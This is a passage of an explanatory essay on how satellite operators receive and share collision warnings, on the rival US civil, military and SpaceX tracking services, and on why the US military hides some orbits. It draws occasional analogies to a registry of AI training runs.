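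When both satellites can manoeuvre, their operators should also talk to each other, since two independent dodges could cancel out. NASA says they have to do this by telephone or email. These attempts often fail. The AMOS Conference's *International SSA Data Providers and Satellite Owner/Operators Workshop Key Findings* (2026), which reports on a September 2025 meeting, describes an operator that found 1,600 payloads in the region where its satellites fly. It had no contact details for about half of them. It wrote to the roughly 60 operators it could identify, and eight replied. Participants at the meeting also reported that contact with China was improving but still took a lot of work, and that some of it depended on personal acquaintances.

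SpaceX avoids some of these conversations by agreeing rules in advance. When another operator's satellite passes through the heights where Starlinks fly, that operator usually has the first chance to move. If the risk is still too high closer to the encounter, SpaceX moves its Starlink instead. SpaceX told the US Federal Communications Commission that, outside such agreements, other operators' satellites moved out of the way of Starlinks fewer than 20 times in six months (SpaceX, 2026).

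### How many warnings, and how many manoeuvres

US Space Command reported an average of 650,000 conjunction data messages a day, for just over 10,000 active satellites, in a demonstration for the United Nations. The demonstration was probably at the training event that BSI (2024), the British standards body, dates to 3 and 4 June 2024. No newer daily count seems to be public, but the number is probably higher now because there are about 70% more active satellites.

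That was about 64 messages per satellite per day, but several can concern the same approach, because each new screening produces another message. The tracking company LeoLabs (2026), for example, updates its alerts five to ten times a day for the five days before an event, so a single approach can generate 25 to 50 of them. Most approaches also carry very little risk. In 2020 the US squadron was sending only about 25 "high-interest" warnings a day for some 3,200 active satellites, according to the Air Force Safety Center's *18 SPCS now predicts debris-on-debris collisions in space, enhancing Space Domain Awareness*. SpaceNews reported at the time that the squadron was trying to reduce the messages its commander called "spam".

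Nearly all warnings, even serious ones, involve objects that would have missed each other anyway. If operators move a satellite whenever the probability of collision reaches 1 in 10,000, and the probabilities are right, then 9,999 out of 10,000 manoeuvres made at that threshold will be unnecessary. Operators can reasonably accept this because a manoeuvre uses some fuel and may briefly interrupt service, while a collision destroys satellites and leaves debris for everybody else. The term "false alarm" is more useful when it refers to a warning that better data or a better calculation would have prevented.

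There is little independent evidence on how common these are. Ecosmic, an Italian company that sells a rival service, compared more than 1,000 alerts from December 2024 to July 2025. It concluded that Space-Track had produced 268 false alerts and missed one critical conjunction, while its own system had produced no false alerts. SpaceNews' *Who has the best map of orbit?* took these figures from a draft that Ecosmic shared before publication, and doesn't explain how the company decided which alerts were false. The result deserves some scepticism until an independent group repeats the comparison.

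SpaceX publishes the best numbers on manoeuvres. Its satellites made 207,152 between December 2025 and May 2026. The Space.com article *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* reports that this was up from 148,696 in the previous six months, and that the total for the year was more than three times that for 2024. It also quotes Hugh Lewis, an astronautics professor at the University of Birmingham, who expects a collision involving a working Starlink satellite.

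Orbit has become more crowded, but the number of collision-avoidance manoeuvres is a poor measure of how much more dangerous it is, because SpaceX now has more satellites and has become more cautious. De Selding made this point in 2025 in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*, when the company had just reported another large rise after lowering its threshold for manoeuvring. Few other operators publish comparable numbers.

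If SpaceX had made each of the 207,152 manoeuvres in response to a collision probability of exactly 3 in 10 million, skipping them all would have led to about 0.06 collisions on average. The true figure is presumably higher, because many of the approaches must have been riskier. Still, SpaceX is clearly making a very large number of manoeuvres to prevent a small number of collisions. It has good reason to, because small risks add up over a large fleet. An operator that ignored 100,000 approaches, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of collision, should expect one collision.

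A few satellites cause a surprising number of these manoeuvres. SpaceX lists the ten objects that its satellites dodged most often. All ten are other operators' satellites, and together they account for 13,541 manoeuvres, or 6.5% of the total. Starlink satellites moved 1,809 times to avoid one Chinese satellite. SpaceX doesn't explain these ten cases, but it complains more generally about operators who manoeuvre without sharing their plans, share physically impossible predictions, or greatly overstate their predictions' accuracy.

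### When providers disagree

Many operators now receive warnings from several sources: the US military, TraCSS, EU SST, and companies that run their own sensors or combine other people's data. Joe Chan, who chairs the Space Data Association, a nonprofit group of satellite operators, said that there is now "almost too much information" and that operators are unsure what to do with it (Rainbow, 2025, *Managing space domain awareness data has become a greater challenge*).

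Some disagreement is unavoidable, even between nearly identical systems. TraCSS uses the same software as the military and gets its tracking data from the military. When Wolff and colleagues gave both systems exactly the same inputs, they produced the same 72,356 messages with only negligible differences. The team then compared two ordinary runs made within minutes of each other. TraCSS had data about three and a half hours newer, and around 10% of the military's messages had no counterpart from TraCSS. New observations and a newer model of the upper atmosphere had moved some objects out of the box. In examples the team plotted over time, major changes usually appeared in TraCSS's messages first, commonly four to eight hours before the military's.

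Besides timing, EU SST differs from TraCSS in its sensors, the size of its boxes, its assumptions about how big satellites are, its method of calculating the collision probability, and its thresholds. In the worked example, an uncertainty of 400 m gives a probability of about 3 in 10,000, which is above the American emergency level but below the level at which EU SST would encourage a manoeuvre. An operator registered with both services could therefore get conflicting guidance even if both calculated the same probability from the same data.

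Borowitz and colleagues think the worst arrangement is for the two operators in a conjunction to be registered with different services. One service may tell its operator that the conjunction is dangerous while the other tells its operator that it isn't, and neither operator knows that the other got a different answer. They suggest that the services share their high-risk messages and tell each other when they are talking to an operator. This would be easier than merging their sensor data, which security and commercial secrecy generally prevent.

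Disagreement between providers is useful evidence that a prediction is shaky, as long as somebody compares their results and can find out why they differ. It can also leave operators unsure which prediction to trust. Matt Hejduk of the Aerospace Corporation, which advises the Commerce Department, told Breaking Defense: "A man with two watches never knows what time it is." But an operator with only one prediction may not know that it's wrong. The Commerce Department has made comparison easier by publishing a set of test conjunctions with an answer key, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Traffic Coordination System for Space* (2026), so that any provider can check its calculations. If several organizations ever estimate the size of the same training run, a shared set of test cases would help them in the same way.

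### Satellites that move unexpectedly

Unannounced manoeuvres disrupt collision warnings as well as the catalog, because a collision probability is useless once the satellite leaves the path used to calculate it. More precise tracking doesn't solve this. *Understanding and Mitigating Data Limitations for Conjunction Assessments*, a paper on the CelesTrak website, warns that even the military's high-accuracy orbits can give operators a false sense of security about satellites that manoeuvre.

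SpaceX describes such a case from late 2025. One of its Starlinks was due to pass another operator's satellite at a distance of about 9,000 m, far enough that the probability of a collision was practically zero. Five hours before the approach, the other satellite manoeuvred, and the predicted miss fell to about 60 m. The other operator hadn't been sharing its satellite's predicted path. SpaceX hasn't published the uncertainties, but with R = 10 m and σ = 100 m, a 60 m miss would mean a collision probability of about 4 in 1,000, or 40 times the common threshold.

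According to SpaceX's *Stargaze*, the company's tracking system detected the change and sent out new messages, and the Starlink reacted within an hour of the detection. Stargaze uses the star trackers on SpaceX's satellites, which are small cameras that use the stars to work out which way a satellite is pointing. Other objects cross their field of view about 30 million times a day. SpaceX says that conventional radars and screening would have been too slow, and that waiting for a person to approve the manoeuvre might also have taken too long. The military's eight-hour cycle supports the first claim, since a manoeuvre five hours before an approach could easily fall between two runs. But SpaceX is describing its own product and doesn't name the other satellite, so outsiders can't easily check the account.

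The Stargaze case was probably a different event from the better-known incident on 12 December 2025, when a newly launched satellite came close to Starlink-6079. That satellite was one of nine on a rocket from the Chinese company CAS Space. Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX vice president, complained that as far as he knew nobody had coordinated the launch with existing satellites. TechSpot quotes him as saying the satellites missed each other by 200 m, compared with 60 m in the Stargaze case. SpaceX had time to respond in the Stargaze case, but Jonathan's Space Report (2026) says that US tracking data for the newly launched satellite came too late for SpaceX to make an avoidance burn. Breaking Defense's *SpaceX unveils ‘Stargaze’ space tracking system* describes the December incident as an unannounced manoeuvre by a Chinese satellite, which sounds more like the Stargaze case and may have added to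 confusion between the two.

The December approach exposed a different weakness. CAS Space replied that the approach happened two days after launch, beyond the period that launch screening usually covers. By then the satellites should ideally have been in the catalog and covered by normal screening. But SpaceX reports that the gap between launch screening and normal screening lasts from one day to several weeks. SpaceX partly covers this gap for its own launches by arranging temporary catalog numbers in advance and uploading its satellites' predicted paths within hours of release. It also releases them at around 300 km, where there are few other objects. Many other operators do neither, and their satellites can spend days among working satellites before any warning system has their positions.

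Stargaze may help with both problems. SpaceX opened it to other operators for free on 25 August 2026, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Expands ‘Stargaze’ Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators* (2026). But it covers only the lower part of low orbit. Richard DalBello, who used to run the Office of Space Commerce, also argues that operators need a neutral public service that doesn't depend on one company's incentives or terms.

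## Who gets tracking data, and on what terms?

SpaceX's near miss in late 2025 happened because another operator moved its satellite without telling SpaceX beforehand. Stargaze detected the move quickly, but that would have been unnecessary if the operator had shared its plans. Several organizations now collect such plans and provide tracking data in return, on terms that vary considerably.

### Three levels of access

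The US military's website, Space-Track, has the most users. US Space Command gives basic access to anyone who registers, collision warnings to satellite operators, and more services to organizations that have signed an agreement with it.

Basic users get the catalog, the element sets and re-entry predictions. They may republish the element sets if they credit Space-Track, and many other tracking websites depend on this permission. They can also see upcoming close approaches between pieces of debris (including dead satellites and rocket bodies). When the command briefed the United Nations, probably in June 2024, Space-Track had more than 180,000 user accounts in over 190 countries.

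To receive warnings, an operator fills in a registration form about itself, its satellite and the launch. Once the military has identified the satellite in orbit, it links the satellite to the operator's account, and only that account can read the conjunction data messages for it. Operators can also look up each other's contact details and manoeuvre plans, where the others have agreed to share them. At the time of the briefing, 785 organizations had these accounts. They don't have to sign a contract or pay, and the terms are the same for a student team with one small satellite as for a company with thousands.

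Organizations that sign a sharing agreement get more data, and get it faster. US Strategic Command, which used to handle these agreements, received the authority to sign them in 2011, and the number grew steadily. Singer's *100th space sharing agreement signed, Romania Space Agency joins* lists agreements with 20 countries, 78 companies and two intergovernmental bodies, the European Space Agency and EUMETSAT. By the time Space Command signed its 100th commercial agreement, it also had agreements with 26 countries and three academic institutions, SpaceNews reported. At the time of the briefing, it had agreements with 142 companies, 35 countries and seven academic organizations.

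The command doesn't seem to have published a total for 2026. The most recent list of countries is in GAO's *Space Operations* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors. It names 33, two fewer than the command gave at the UN. The command may have counted the two intergovernmental bodies as countries, which would explain the difference. The list includes close allies such as Australia and the United Kingdom, and countries with small space programmes such as Peru and Uruguay, but not China or Russia.

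Under these agreements, the partner may supply data from its own sensors as well as receive American data. US law allows the Secretary of Defense to exchange data this way only when necessary for the country's national security interests. Defense officials told GAO that the law was meant to support flight safety, not military operations. They added that the agreements had proved a useful way to start working with countries that had never invested in military space systems.

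Space-Track puts the fewest conditions on the information that prevents collisions and requires agreements only for extras. If the military had demanded a signed agreement before sending any warnings, operators in countries on poor terms with the United States would probably not have received them, and their satellites would have been more dangerous to American ones.

### What operators choose to share

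Operators can voluntarily give Space-Track their contact details, planned manoeuvres and basic facts about each satellite, such as its size. They choose whether to share each item with all other operators or only with the military. If they make a satellite's details public, those details appear in the warnings that other operators receive.

The private setting slows contact between operators in an emergency. Suppose two satellites are due to pass dangerously close to each other in ten hours, and one operator has kept its contact details private. If the other operator asks the military for those details, the military first has to contact the private operator and ask for permission to share them. If that operator doesn't answer until the morning, most of the ten hours may be gone, and a later burn needs more fuel to achieve the same separation.

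Some operators presumably have good reasons for secrecy. A manoeuvre plan can show a competitor that a satellite is moving to serve a new market, or that it is nearly out of fuel. But an operator that chooses the private setting gets all the benefit of secrecy and bears only part of the harm, since the delay affects the other satellite too. The command strongly encourages operators to share their details but doesn't require it, and encouragement hasn't been enough. The operator that wrote to about 60 others got eight replies.

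Predicted orbits are shared in a similar way. An operator uploads its ephemeris to a folder that normally only it and the military can open. Some operators have opened their folders to all other operators, and a few share their predictions with every Space-Track user. SpaceX does this for its whole Starlink fleet, and NASA does it for the International Space Station.

### The operators' own pool

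Operators can also share data without going through a government. Three competing companies, Inmarsat, Intelsat and SES, founded the Space Data Association in 2009, the year of the Iridium collision. Their satellites were mostly in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, where they move in step with the Earth's rotation and need regular small burns to stay in place. Each company knew its own planned burns, which the military's catalog didn't include, so the companies could improve on the military's warnings by combining their data.

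The operators were also commercial rivals, so they needed rules about how each could use the others' data. Members send their satellites' orbits and planned manoeuvres to a shared data centre, which checks for close approaches. A legal agreement limits the use of the data to purposes such as avoiding collisions and resolving radio interference, and gives members a remedy if somebody misuses it. Members can therefore learn of a close approach by a competitor's satellite without receiving the competitor's complete plans.

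AI developers have much the same worry about revealing their training plans to each other, and a pool with contractual limits on use might suit them better than a government database. But a pool covers only those who join. The satellite association has no access to the plans of operators that stay out, so its members still need the military's catalog for everything else in orbit. A similar pool for training runs would have no such backup unless someone observed the runs independently.

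### From a military service to a civil one

In June 2018 President Trump signed Space Policy Directive 3, ordering the Commerce Department to offer basic tracking data and warnings of collisions and re-entries so that the military could concentrate on protecting American access to space. More than 70% of the spacecraft in orbit are now privately owned, according to an April 2026 presentation by the Office of Space Commerce, so a civil agency is a natural choice to deal with their owners.

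The Office of Space Commerce took six years to produce a first version of TraCSS. Its *TraCSS Welcomes SpaceX as 10th Beta User* describes the early stages. When the system started in September 2024, it sent warnings to test users through Space-Track. A release in May 2025 let operators upload a planned path at any time and get results within two to five minutes, and let companies with large fleets submit thousands of paths at once.

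The presentation shows that the Office is also changing who can see what. It planned to publish everything unless it had a specific security or commercial reason not to.

| User | Space-Track | TraCSS |
|---|---|---|
| General public | Free account required. Catalog, element sets, re-entry predictions, close approaches between debris | No account required. Catalog, element sets, operators' predicted paths, notices of breakups |
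| Satellite operators | Warnings for their own satellites, contact directory, manoeuvre plans that others share | Warnings for their own satellites, contact directory, screening on demand, re-entry predictions |
| Governments | More data and faster service, by signed agreement | Read-only view of safety information for their country's spacecraft |

Space-Track and TraCSS differ most in how they treat ephemerides, the operators' own predictions of where their satellites will be. Space-Track keeps these private unless the operator decides otherwise. The Office tells operators that it will publish any ephemerides they send to TraCSS. Other warning services can then use the same files, so operators don't have to upload them to each system separately. Publication probably deters some operators who would have shared their plans with the military alone, but those who do take part help everyone.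 A registry of training runs would also have to decide whether submissions are private by default, and that decision deserves some thought because many people never change a default.

The Office also planned to publish the military's more accurate orbits, and warnings above a certain level of risk. It would remove the orbits' covariance, the numbers that describe how uncertain a position is. Outsiders would know more precisely where an object is likely to be, but without the covariance they couldn't properly calculate the probability of a collision from these files alone.

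Operators have joined quickly. TraCSS had 17 pilot organizations in February 2026, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *OSC Opens TraCSS “Waitlist” for Satellite Operators* (2026), and 35 by 17 April. By December the office counted 94 organizations with more than 15,635 satellites, equal to roughly 90% of the active satellites CelesTrak counted in November. But SpaceX alone has about 11,000 satellites, so the share of satellites covered is a poor measure of how many operators take part. The 94 organizations are far fewer than the 785 with operator accounts on Space-Track.

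Fourteen governments also have accounts: Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Finland, Germany, Israel, Italy, Norway, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Goes Global* reports that the United Kingdom and Australia were the first to join. These read-only accounts let a government see whether satellites affiliated with its country are in danger, which it might otherwise learn only from the operators. Egypt, Singapore and Switzerland aren't on GAO's list of countries with military sharing agreements, so some governments may find a civil service easier to join, although three countries aren't much evidence.

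### Who pays, and who is liable

TraCSS has been under threat of cancellation for much of its short existence. Its parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), proposed ending the program's federal funding in the fiscal 2026 budget. The plan would have cut the Office of Space Commerce's budget from $65 million in 2024 to $10 million, according to Payload's *NOAA Proposes Terminating TraCSS Program*.

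NOAA's reasons were that the Office had failed to build the system by the end of the Biden administration, and that private companies and the military could now manage traffic in orbit together. The first was only partly fair, since operators had been testing TraCSS since September 2024, when Biden was still in office. Richard DalBello, who ran the Office at the time, disputed the second. He told Payload that the military lacked the capacity to look after a fast-growing commercial sector, and that no single company offered an authoritative service for everybody. He was defending his own programme, but the disagreements between providers support him on the need for a coordinator.

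Congress kept funding the Office, which received $52.5 million for 2026. The administration then asked for $11 million for 2027. At a House hearing, members complained that the request didn't mention TraCSS. Taylor Jordan, the Office's current director, replied that the work would continue, according to FedScoop's *Space commerce official says TraCSS work continues despite budget uncertainty*. Jordan also said the Office was considering whether a contractor should own the system, or whether the government should buy the data as a service or keep running the system itself.

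Jewett (2026) reports in *TraCSS Traffic Coordination System Remains in Pilot Mode Due to Budget 'Uncertainty'* that the system was still officially a pilot on 26 August because of uncertainty about its budget. An anonymous industry source told FedScoop that TraCSS was essentially operational already and that the Office could simply say so. The uncertainty matters more than the label, because an operator has to write software and train staff to use a new warning service, and may reasonably put this off if the service could be cut in the next budget.

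Tracking data may also stop being free. Space Policy Directive 3 said in 2018 that the basic services should be "free of direct user fees". The Office of Space Commerce's 2026 overview of TraCSS doesn't repeat this, and Jordan told the House hearing that the Office was looking at a fee-based system.

The Office's 2026 budget comes to about $3,000 per active satellite. A fee of that size would be trivial for the operator of a large communications satellite but noticeable for a university with a 10 cm cube satellite. If small operators left to avoid the fee, everyone else would lose access to those operators' contact details and predicted paths. More than 60% of the total would also fall to SpaceX, which now runs its own free warning service and might decide not to pay. Charging by satellite could therefore leave TraCSS as dependent on SpaceX as it now is on Congress.

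The Office of Space Commerce provides the service "as is", with no promise that the data will be free of errors or that access won't be interrupted. It also says the US government is immune from any lawsuit over the data, so an operator that loses a satellite after a mistaken or missing warning can't recover the cost from the government. This protection probably makes the warnings possible. Nearly all useful collision warnings are uncertain, and an agency that had to pay for each mistake would be tempted to send only the warnings it was sure of.

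### Warnings in exchange for data

SpaceX offers Stargaze on different terms. Operators don't pay, but they have to submit their satellites' predicted paths (ephemerides). SpaceX checks these against objects its star trackers have detected and the paths of other participants' satellites, and sends warnings within minutes. The company tested the arrangement with more than a dozen operators and planned to open it to others in the spring of 2026, but didn't do so until 25 August. According to SatNews, outside operators have to supply precise GPS positions and schedules of planned manoeuvres.

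Through Space-Track, the military sends warnings whether or not an operator shares its plans, so an operator can keep its plans secret and still benefit from everyone else's openness. Stargaze avoids this weakness by excluding operators that don't share their plans. SpaceX also does what it asks of others, since it publishes its own satellites' predicted paths every hour.

But this condition excludes the operators whose satellites are hardest to predict, and who therefore most need warnings. If two of those satellites are about to collide, Stargaze warns neither operator, although the fragments would threaten everyone's satellites, including Starlinks. For safety alone, it would be better to warn these operators anyway. SpaceX's rule makes sense if the prospect of free warnings persuades enough of them to start sharing, but nobody has yet published evidence on whether it does.

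SpaceX compares its policy to aviation, where aircraft broadcast their positions and flight plans to avoid each other. The comparison is a good argument for publishing predicted paths but a weaker one for sending them to SpaceX, because airlines file their flight plans with air traffic control, which doesn't compete with them, rather than with the largest airline.

Stargaze can't replace the military's sensors either. It can track objects down to about half a metre across, while the military can track them down to about 10 cm, so a service that relied on Stargaze alone would give no warning of most small debris. The sizes come from *美軍准 SpaceX 獲敏感衛星數據 引發太空交通壟斷疑慮* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese report based partly on a Guardian investigation.

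A deal with the military may fill this gap. SpaceX agreed to supply Stargaze's observations in exchange for access to US Space Command's High Accuracy Catalog, Breaking Defense reported on 23 September 2026 (cited in EconoTimes, *SpaceX Data Deal Links Stargaze to U.S. Space Tracking Catalog*, 2026). 林 adds that the data includes vector covariance messages, which give an object's position and speed and the uncertainty in both. The Commerce Department planned to remove these uncertainty estimates from the orbits it publishes. The military has restricted the messages because they could show foreign governments how well the United States can watch their satellites.

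The headline of Democracy Now!'s *Las fuerzas armadas de EE.UU. otorgan a SpaceX acceso a los datos* (2026) calls the data shared with SpaceX the Pentagon's most secret tracking data, while the Space Force says that its exchanges with companies use controlled but unclassified information. The Space Force's description is probably more accurate, because the most secret tracking data would be classified. Still, most of SpaceX's competitors don't have this data, and neither party to the deal has made its full scope public.

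The military already gets data from companies, usually by paying for it. GAO found in August 2026 that one Space Force office spent $76.8 million on commercial data and services between January 2023 and September 2025. Only part of this was for tracking objects in orbit. SpaceX's deal is an exchange, in which the government gets observations from about 30,000 cameras in orbit without building any. Companies that sell tracking data are worried, with some reason, because they now compete with a rival that gives its warnings away and may be able to use government data to improve them.

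Cole Donovan, who used to work on TraCSS, compared the arrangement to letting one trucking company control all the traffic lights and turn them red whenever a competitor wanted to pass. The comparison overstates SpaceX's power, because SpaceX can warn other operators but can't stop them from flying where they like. It would also be foolish for SpaceX to withhold or falsify warnings about serious collisions, because it has about 11,000 satellites in low orbit and would suffer more than anyone from the debris.

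The conflict of interest is more likely to affect the terms of the service. SpaceX could start charging once operators depended on it, or change what they must submit. It could use a competitor's manoeuvre plans to learn where that competitor intends to offer service next. It could also favour rules about who moves first that suit a company with a large fleet and automatic avoidance. There is no evidence that SpaceX has done any of this with Stargaze, but it has changed its satellite internet service at short notice. In October 2026 it restricted Starlink connections for fast-moving objects over Ukraine, which disrupted military aircraft and drones. According to Democracy Now!, Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, first attributed the decision to the Trump administration and later admitted restricting the service deliberately.

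Musk's former role in government makes the question more sensitive. Democracy Now! reports that the Department of Government Efficiency, which Musk led, dismissed dozens of TraCSS employees in 2025. The public service lost these staff shortly before the appearance of Stargaze, a private service that could take over much of its work. The department made deep cuts across the government, and the dismissals don't prove that anyone meant to help Stargaze.

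A registry that relied on cloud companies to report their customers' training runs would face the same conflict. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computers to other AI developers and also train their own models, so they would be reporting on competitors and learning about their plans in the process. A public body could reduce the problem by receiving the reports directly and keeping them from the companies' AI teams.

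Satellite operators can protect themselves by using both services. An operator that sends its ephemeris to Stargaze can send the same file to TraCSS, which makes it available to every other provider, so SpaceX gains no exclusive knowledge of the operator's plans. The operator can also compare the two sets of warnings, and it will still get those from TraCSS if SpaceX changes its terms. Using both takes little extra work once the operator has automated its uploads, but it requires the government to keep paying for TraCSS.

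## How can a catalog keep secrets and still be useful?

The US military normally withholds the uncertainty estimates that SpaceX now receives. It also hides the orbits of some satellites and says little about what its sensors can do.

A spy satellite in low orbit can photograph a place only while it passes nearby, so anyone who knows its orbit can work out when to hide things. A 2008 report by the French Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, openly explains that armed forces that know when observation satellites pass over can conceal an activity or deliberately let the satellites see it.

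Accurate orbits are sensitive for a different reason. Like the uncertainty estimates, they show how well the sensors work. Bird's *Sharing Space Situational Awareness Data*, a US Strategic Command paper from about 2010, describes two sets of orbits. The military publishes only the less accurate ones, as element sets that follow an object's average path. Computers calculate the more accurate orbits by adding up the forces on the object step by step, including drag, the pull of the Sun and Moon, and the pressure of sunlight. The military shared these orbits only with operators whose satellites were involved in a close approach.

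Withholding accurate orbits can mislead satellite operators. One operator, relying on the public orbits, moved its satellite to avoid a piece of debris. The military then checked its accurate orbits and found that the approach hadn't been close enough for an emergency warning. In Bird's view, the operator had wasted fuel.

### Published, listed or left out

The military can publish an object's orbit, list the object without its orbit, or leave it off the public list altogether.

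| Treatment | What the public can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | A catalog entry and regular element sets | GPS satellites |
| Listing without an orbit | A catalog entry with the orbit left blank | Satellites that intercept radio signals from high latitudes |
| Omission | Nothing | Some of the roughly 6,000 unpublished objects that Bird mentions |

On 17 May 2026, CelesTrak counted 701 restricted objects, which are listed without an orbit. They made up about 2% of the catalogued objects in orbit. Of these, 357 were active satellites, and almost half were inactive: 69 dead satellites, 64 rocket bodies and 211 pieces of debris.

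Some of these objects are more secret than others. In *Time for common sense with the satellite catalog*, a 2017 article in The Space Review, a former Air Force orbital analyst explains that the military classifies the missions and orbits of some satellites, but marks the orbits of others merely "For Official Use Only". The second group includes a series of military weather satellites. The Air Force used to publish their orbits, and still did for many of the older ones, but sometime in 1990 somebody restricted the new ones. He thinks this achieved nothing, since the satellites are large and easy to track.

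The military can also stop publishing orbits it used to release. SpaceWar (1999) reported that in March 1999, during the conflict in Yugoslavia, US Space Command stopped publishing tracking data on American military satellites, although it didn't consider the data classified.

A listing without an orbit tells outsiders that the object exists, so they can count such objects and ask about them, which they can't do with objects the catalog omits. Bird's 6,000 unpublished objects included some classified ones, but also many ordinary analyst objects that hadn't yet qualified for the catalog. An outsider who finds an unlisted object therefore can't tell whether the military is hiding it or hasn't identified it. A registry of training runs that allowed secret entries could avoid this ambiguity by publishing how many it held.

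### Why hide a rocket stage?

A spent rocket stage has no mission to protect, but keeping its orbit secret can help hide the satellite it carried. Operators at the Alaskan missile-warning radar where the former analyst once worked often confused the two, even though satellites usually hold steady and return a steady echo, while a discarded stage's echo varies a lot. A foreign radar crew could make the same mistake and hide its activities when the stage passes over rather than when the satellite does. If the US published the stage's orbit, it would correct that mistake.

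The same reasoning probably applies to debris, because analysts can trace fragments back to the object that shed them. In both cases, the reasoning weakens once the satellite stops working, because it no longer matters much whether a foreign radar crew can pick it out. The former analyst would release the orbits then.

Secrecy may also cause other people's records to miss events. The catalog lists 11 pieces of debris from a rocket stage used on the space shuttle mission STS-53, but the 2008 edition of NASA's history of satellite breakups, the latest when the analyst wrote, didn't include this breakup. The history also left out fragments shed by the restricted weather satellites, though it recorded similar events on the equivalent civilian satellites, whose orbits were public. The analyst suspects that secrecy caused the omissions. The comparison between the two kinds of weather satellite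 supports him, although he doesn't show how NASA compiled the list.

Re-entries are a more serious problem, because large pieces can reach the ground. In November 2015 a Centaur rocket stage with a withheld orbit came down over southeastern Spain without public warning, and a Delta II stage did the same over Mongolia. Nobody was hurt. The catalog still listed both stages as in orbit when the analyst wrote about them in 2017, although the Air Force had already collected pieces from Mongolia and the secrecy no longer had a clear purpose.

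### Warnings from inside a classified system

The military can still warn operators about objects it keeps secret, because it does the calculations on its own computers. The operator uploads its satellite's predicted path to an unclassified website, and the military moves the file into the classified system. In 2010 analysts did this by hand while the military worked on an automatic link. The software then compares the path with every object the military is tracking, "including those not publicly shared", as Bird puts it, and the operator receives only the result.

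According to the August 2026 edition of NASA's *CA Handbook*, the military still does the screening at its own facility and sends out only the results. An operator without an account may get basic details by email in an emergency. For NASA's robotic spacecraft, the agency's own contractors work on the military's operations floor at Vandenberg and run the calculations themselves, so they can adapt the output to NASA's needs.

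No public official document seems to explain what the military tells an operator when the other object is secret. The normal message would reveal the secret object's orbit, because it contains both objects' positions and velocities, and an object's position and velocity at the same moment are enough to calculate its orbit. The military must therefore leave something out of the message or handle these cases some other way.

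The civil warning service doesn't settle the question. The Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Spec 001 v2.1 CDM* (2026) includes a field for a message's classification, but both example values begin with "UNCLASSIFIED". According to the office's *TraCSS User Handbook* (2026), the military will continue to manage space traffic when its own satellites or national security are involved. That may mean it contacts operators directly about secret objects, but the handbook doesn't specify this.

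The military could move the secret satellite and tell the operator nothing, if the satellite still works and has fuel. Or it could send only the time of the approach and the miss distance. Until 2010 all emergency warnings were roughly like this, and operators complained that they couldn't tell how likely a collision was or which way to move. After the military began to include the uncertainty in the miss distance, one operator found within two weeks that it could skip two manoeuvres.

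The military could also let the operator propose a manoeuvre and reply only that the new path is safe or unsafe. Operators used to have to plan all their manoeuvres this way, one proposal at a time, which Bird compares to the children's game Marco Polo. This was needlessly slow for ordinary debris, but it avoids disclosing a secret object's orbit. An operator could still work out roughly where the object was by submitting enough slightly different paths, so the military would need to limit the number of questions. Any registry that answered questions about confidential training runs would need a similar limit.

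The operator also has to trust an answer it can't check, even when the other object isn't secret. The satellite company Intelsat once planned to move its satellite IS-709 and calculated that it might pass too close to the Russian satellite Raduga 1-7. SpaceNews reported that the US operations center told Intelsat a close approach was unlikely but gave no supporting details. Intelsat had to decide for itself whether to go ahead. Its chief executive complained to senior Air Force officers, and about a month later a general replied that the Air Force remained committed to the data-sharing programme.

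### The French radar

In June 2007 French officials announced that they had found some of the satellites the United States was hiding. They had used Graves, a radar designed as a technology demonstrator. French officials told SpaceNews that comparing it with the American network was like comparing a small sailboat to an ocean liner. Graves cost 30 million euros to build and about 1 million a year to run. Its transmitters at Broye-lès-Pesmes sweep the sky, and 100 antennas on a plateau 400 km away pick up the echoes.

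After 16 months of operation, Graves had located some 2,000 objects in low orbit. Almost all were in the American catalog, but 20 to 30 satellites were not. The French concluded that most of these were American reconnaissance satellites. The news reports don't distinguish a satellite with no entry from one listed without an orbit, so some may have been in the catalog under cover names.

France objected that the United States published the orbits of French military satellites while hiding those of its own. The Space.com article *French Say 'Non' to U.S. Disclosure of Secret Satellites* reports that when French officials raised the differences with their American colleagues, the Americans replied that anything missing from their catalog didn't exist. "So I guess we have been tracking objects that do not exist," one French official said, adding that some of them had solar panels.

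Colonel Yves Blin, deputy head of the space division of the French joint defence staff, said France wanted the United States to stop publishing the locations of sensitive French satellites, and in return would keep quiet about what it had found. But he said France didn't yet have "enough cards in our hand" to start negotiating. Graves could detect a satellite but couldn't identify it, so the French first wanted more information from TIRA, a German radar that can produce images of satellites. French officials also said they had no plans to publish their data.

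An editorial in SpaceNews nevertheless treated Blin's offer as a threat to publish. It agreed that France had a point about fairness, but urged the French to stay silent because countries such as Iran and North Korea might not know where the American satellites were. It suggested that the two governments negotiate an agreement, which could later include other countries.

There is no public evidence that France and the United States ever made the trade Blin described, but they later cooperated on tracking. In February 2011 their defence ministers signed a statement of principles on sharing data, which a French official said mainly concerned Graves. SpaceNews' report on the signing mentioned French irritation that the public catalog had included France's Helios spy satellites, but no agreement to remove them. In April 2015 the two countries extended their cooperation because they wanted to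 exchange classified information, according to Defense News' *Deal breathes new life into France's space surveillance radar* (2016). In late 2017 the head of French military space operations told parliament that the Americans gave France access to some of their data, "especially to the entire catalog of debris". The translation comes from Satellite Observation's *Hearing of the French Joint Commander for Space* (2018), a blog post that adds, in its own commentary, that France supplies Graves data in return.

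France also uses Graves to protect its satellites from objects that the United States doesn't list. According to a 2019 report by the Assemblée nationale, France's collision-avoidance centre gets free warnings from the American military, and the French air force supplements them with its own radar data, notably on objects excluded from the public American catalog. In 2017 the centre received 2.5 million warning messages about 60,000 approaches, asked the air force for extra measurements on 19 of them, and recommended 14 avoidance manoeuvres. Perhaps the American warnings about secret objects leave out something the French need, or perhaps France prefers not to depend on them. Either way, most operators don't have their own radar to supplement the warnings.

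The Graves case also shows that a cheap radar with limited coverage can weaken another country's secrecy. In 2008 the radar could follow only about 30% of the objects in low orbit, and it missed anything smaller than a square metre. But many spy satellites are large and fly low, so it could still find them. If outsiders ever learn to detect large training runs, even a method that misses many of them might expose the biggest secret ones.

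### Amateurs and companies

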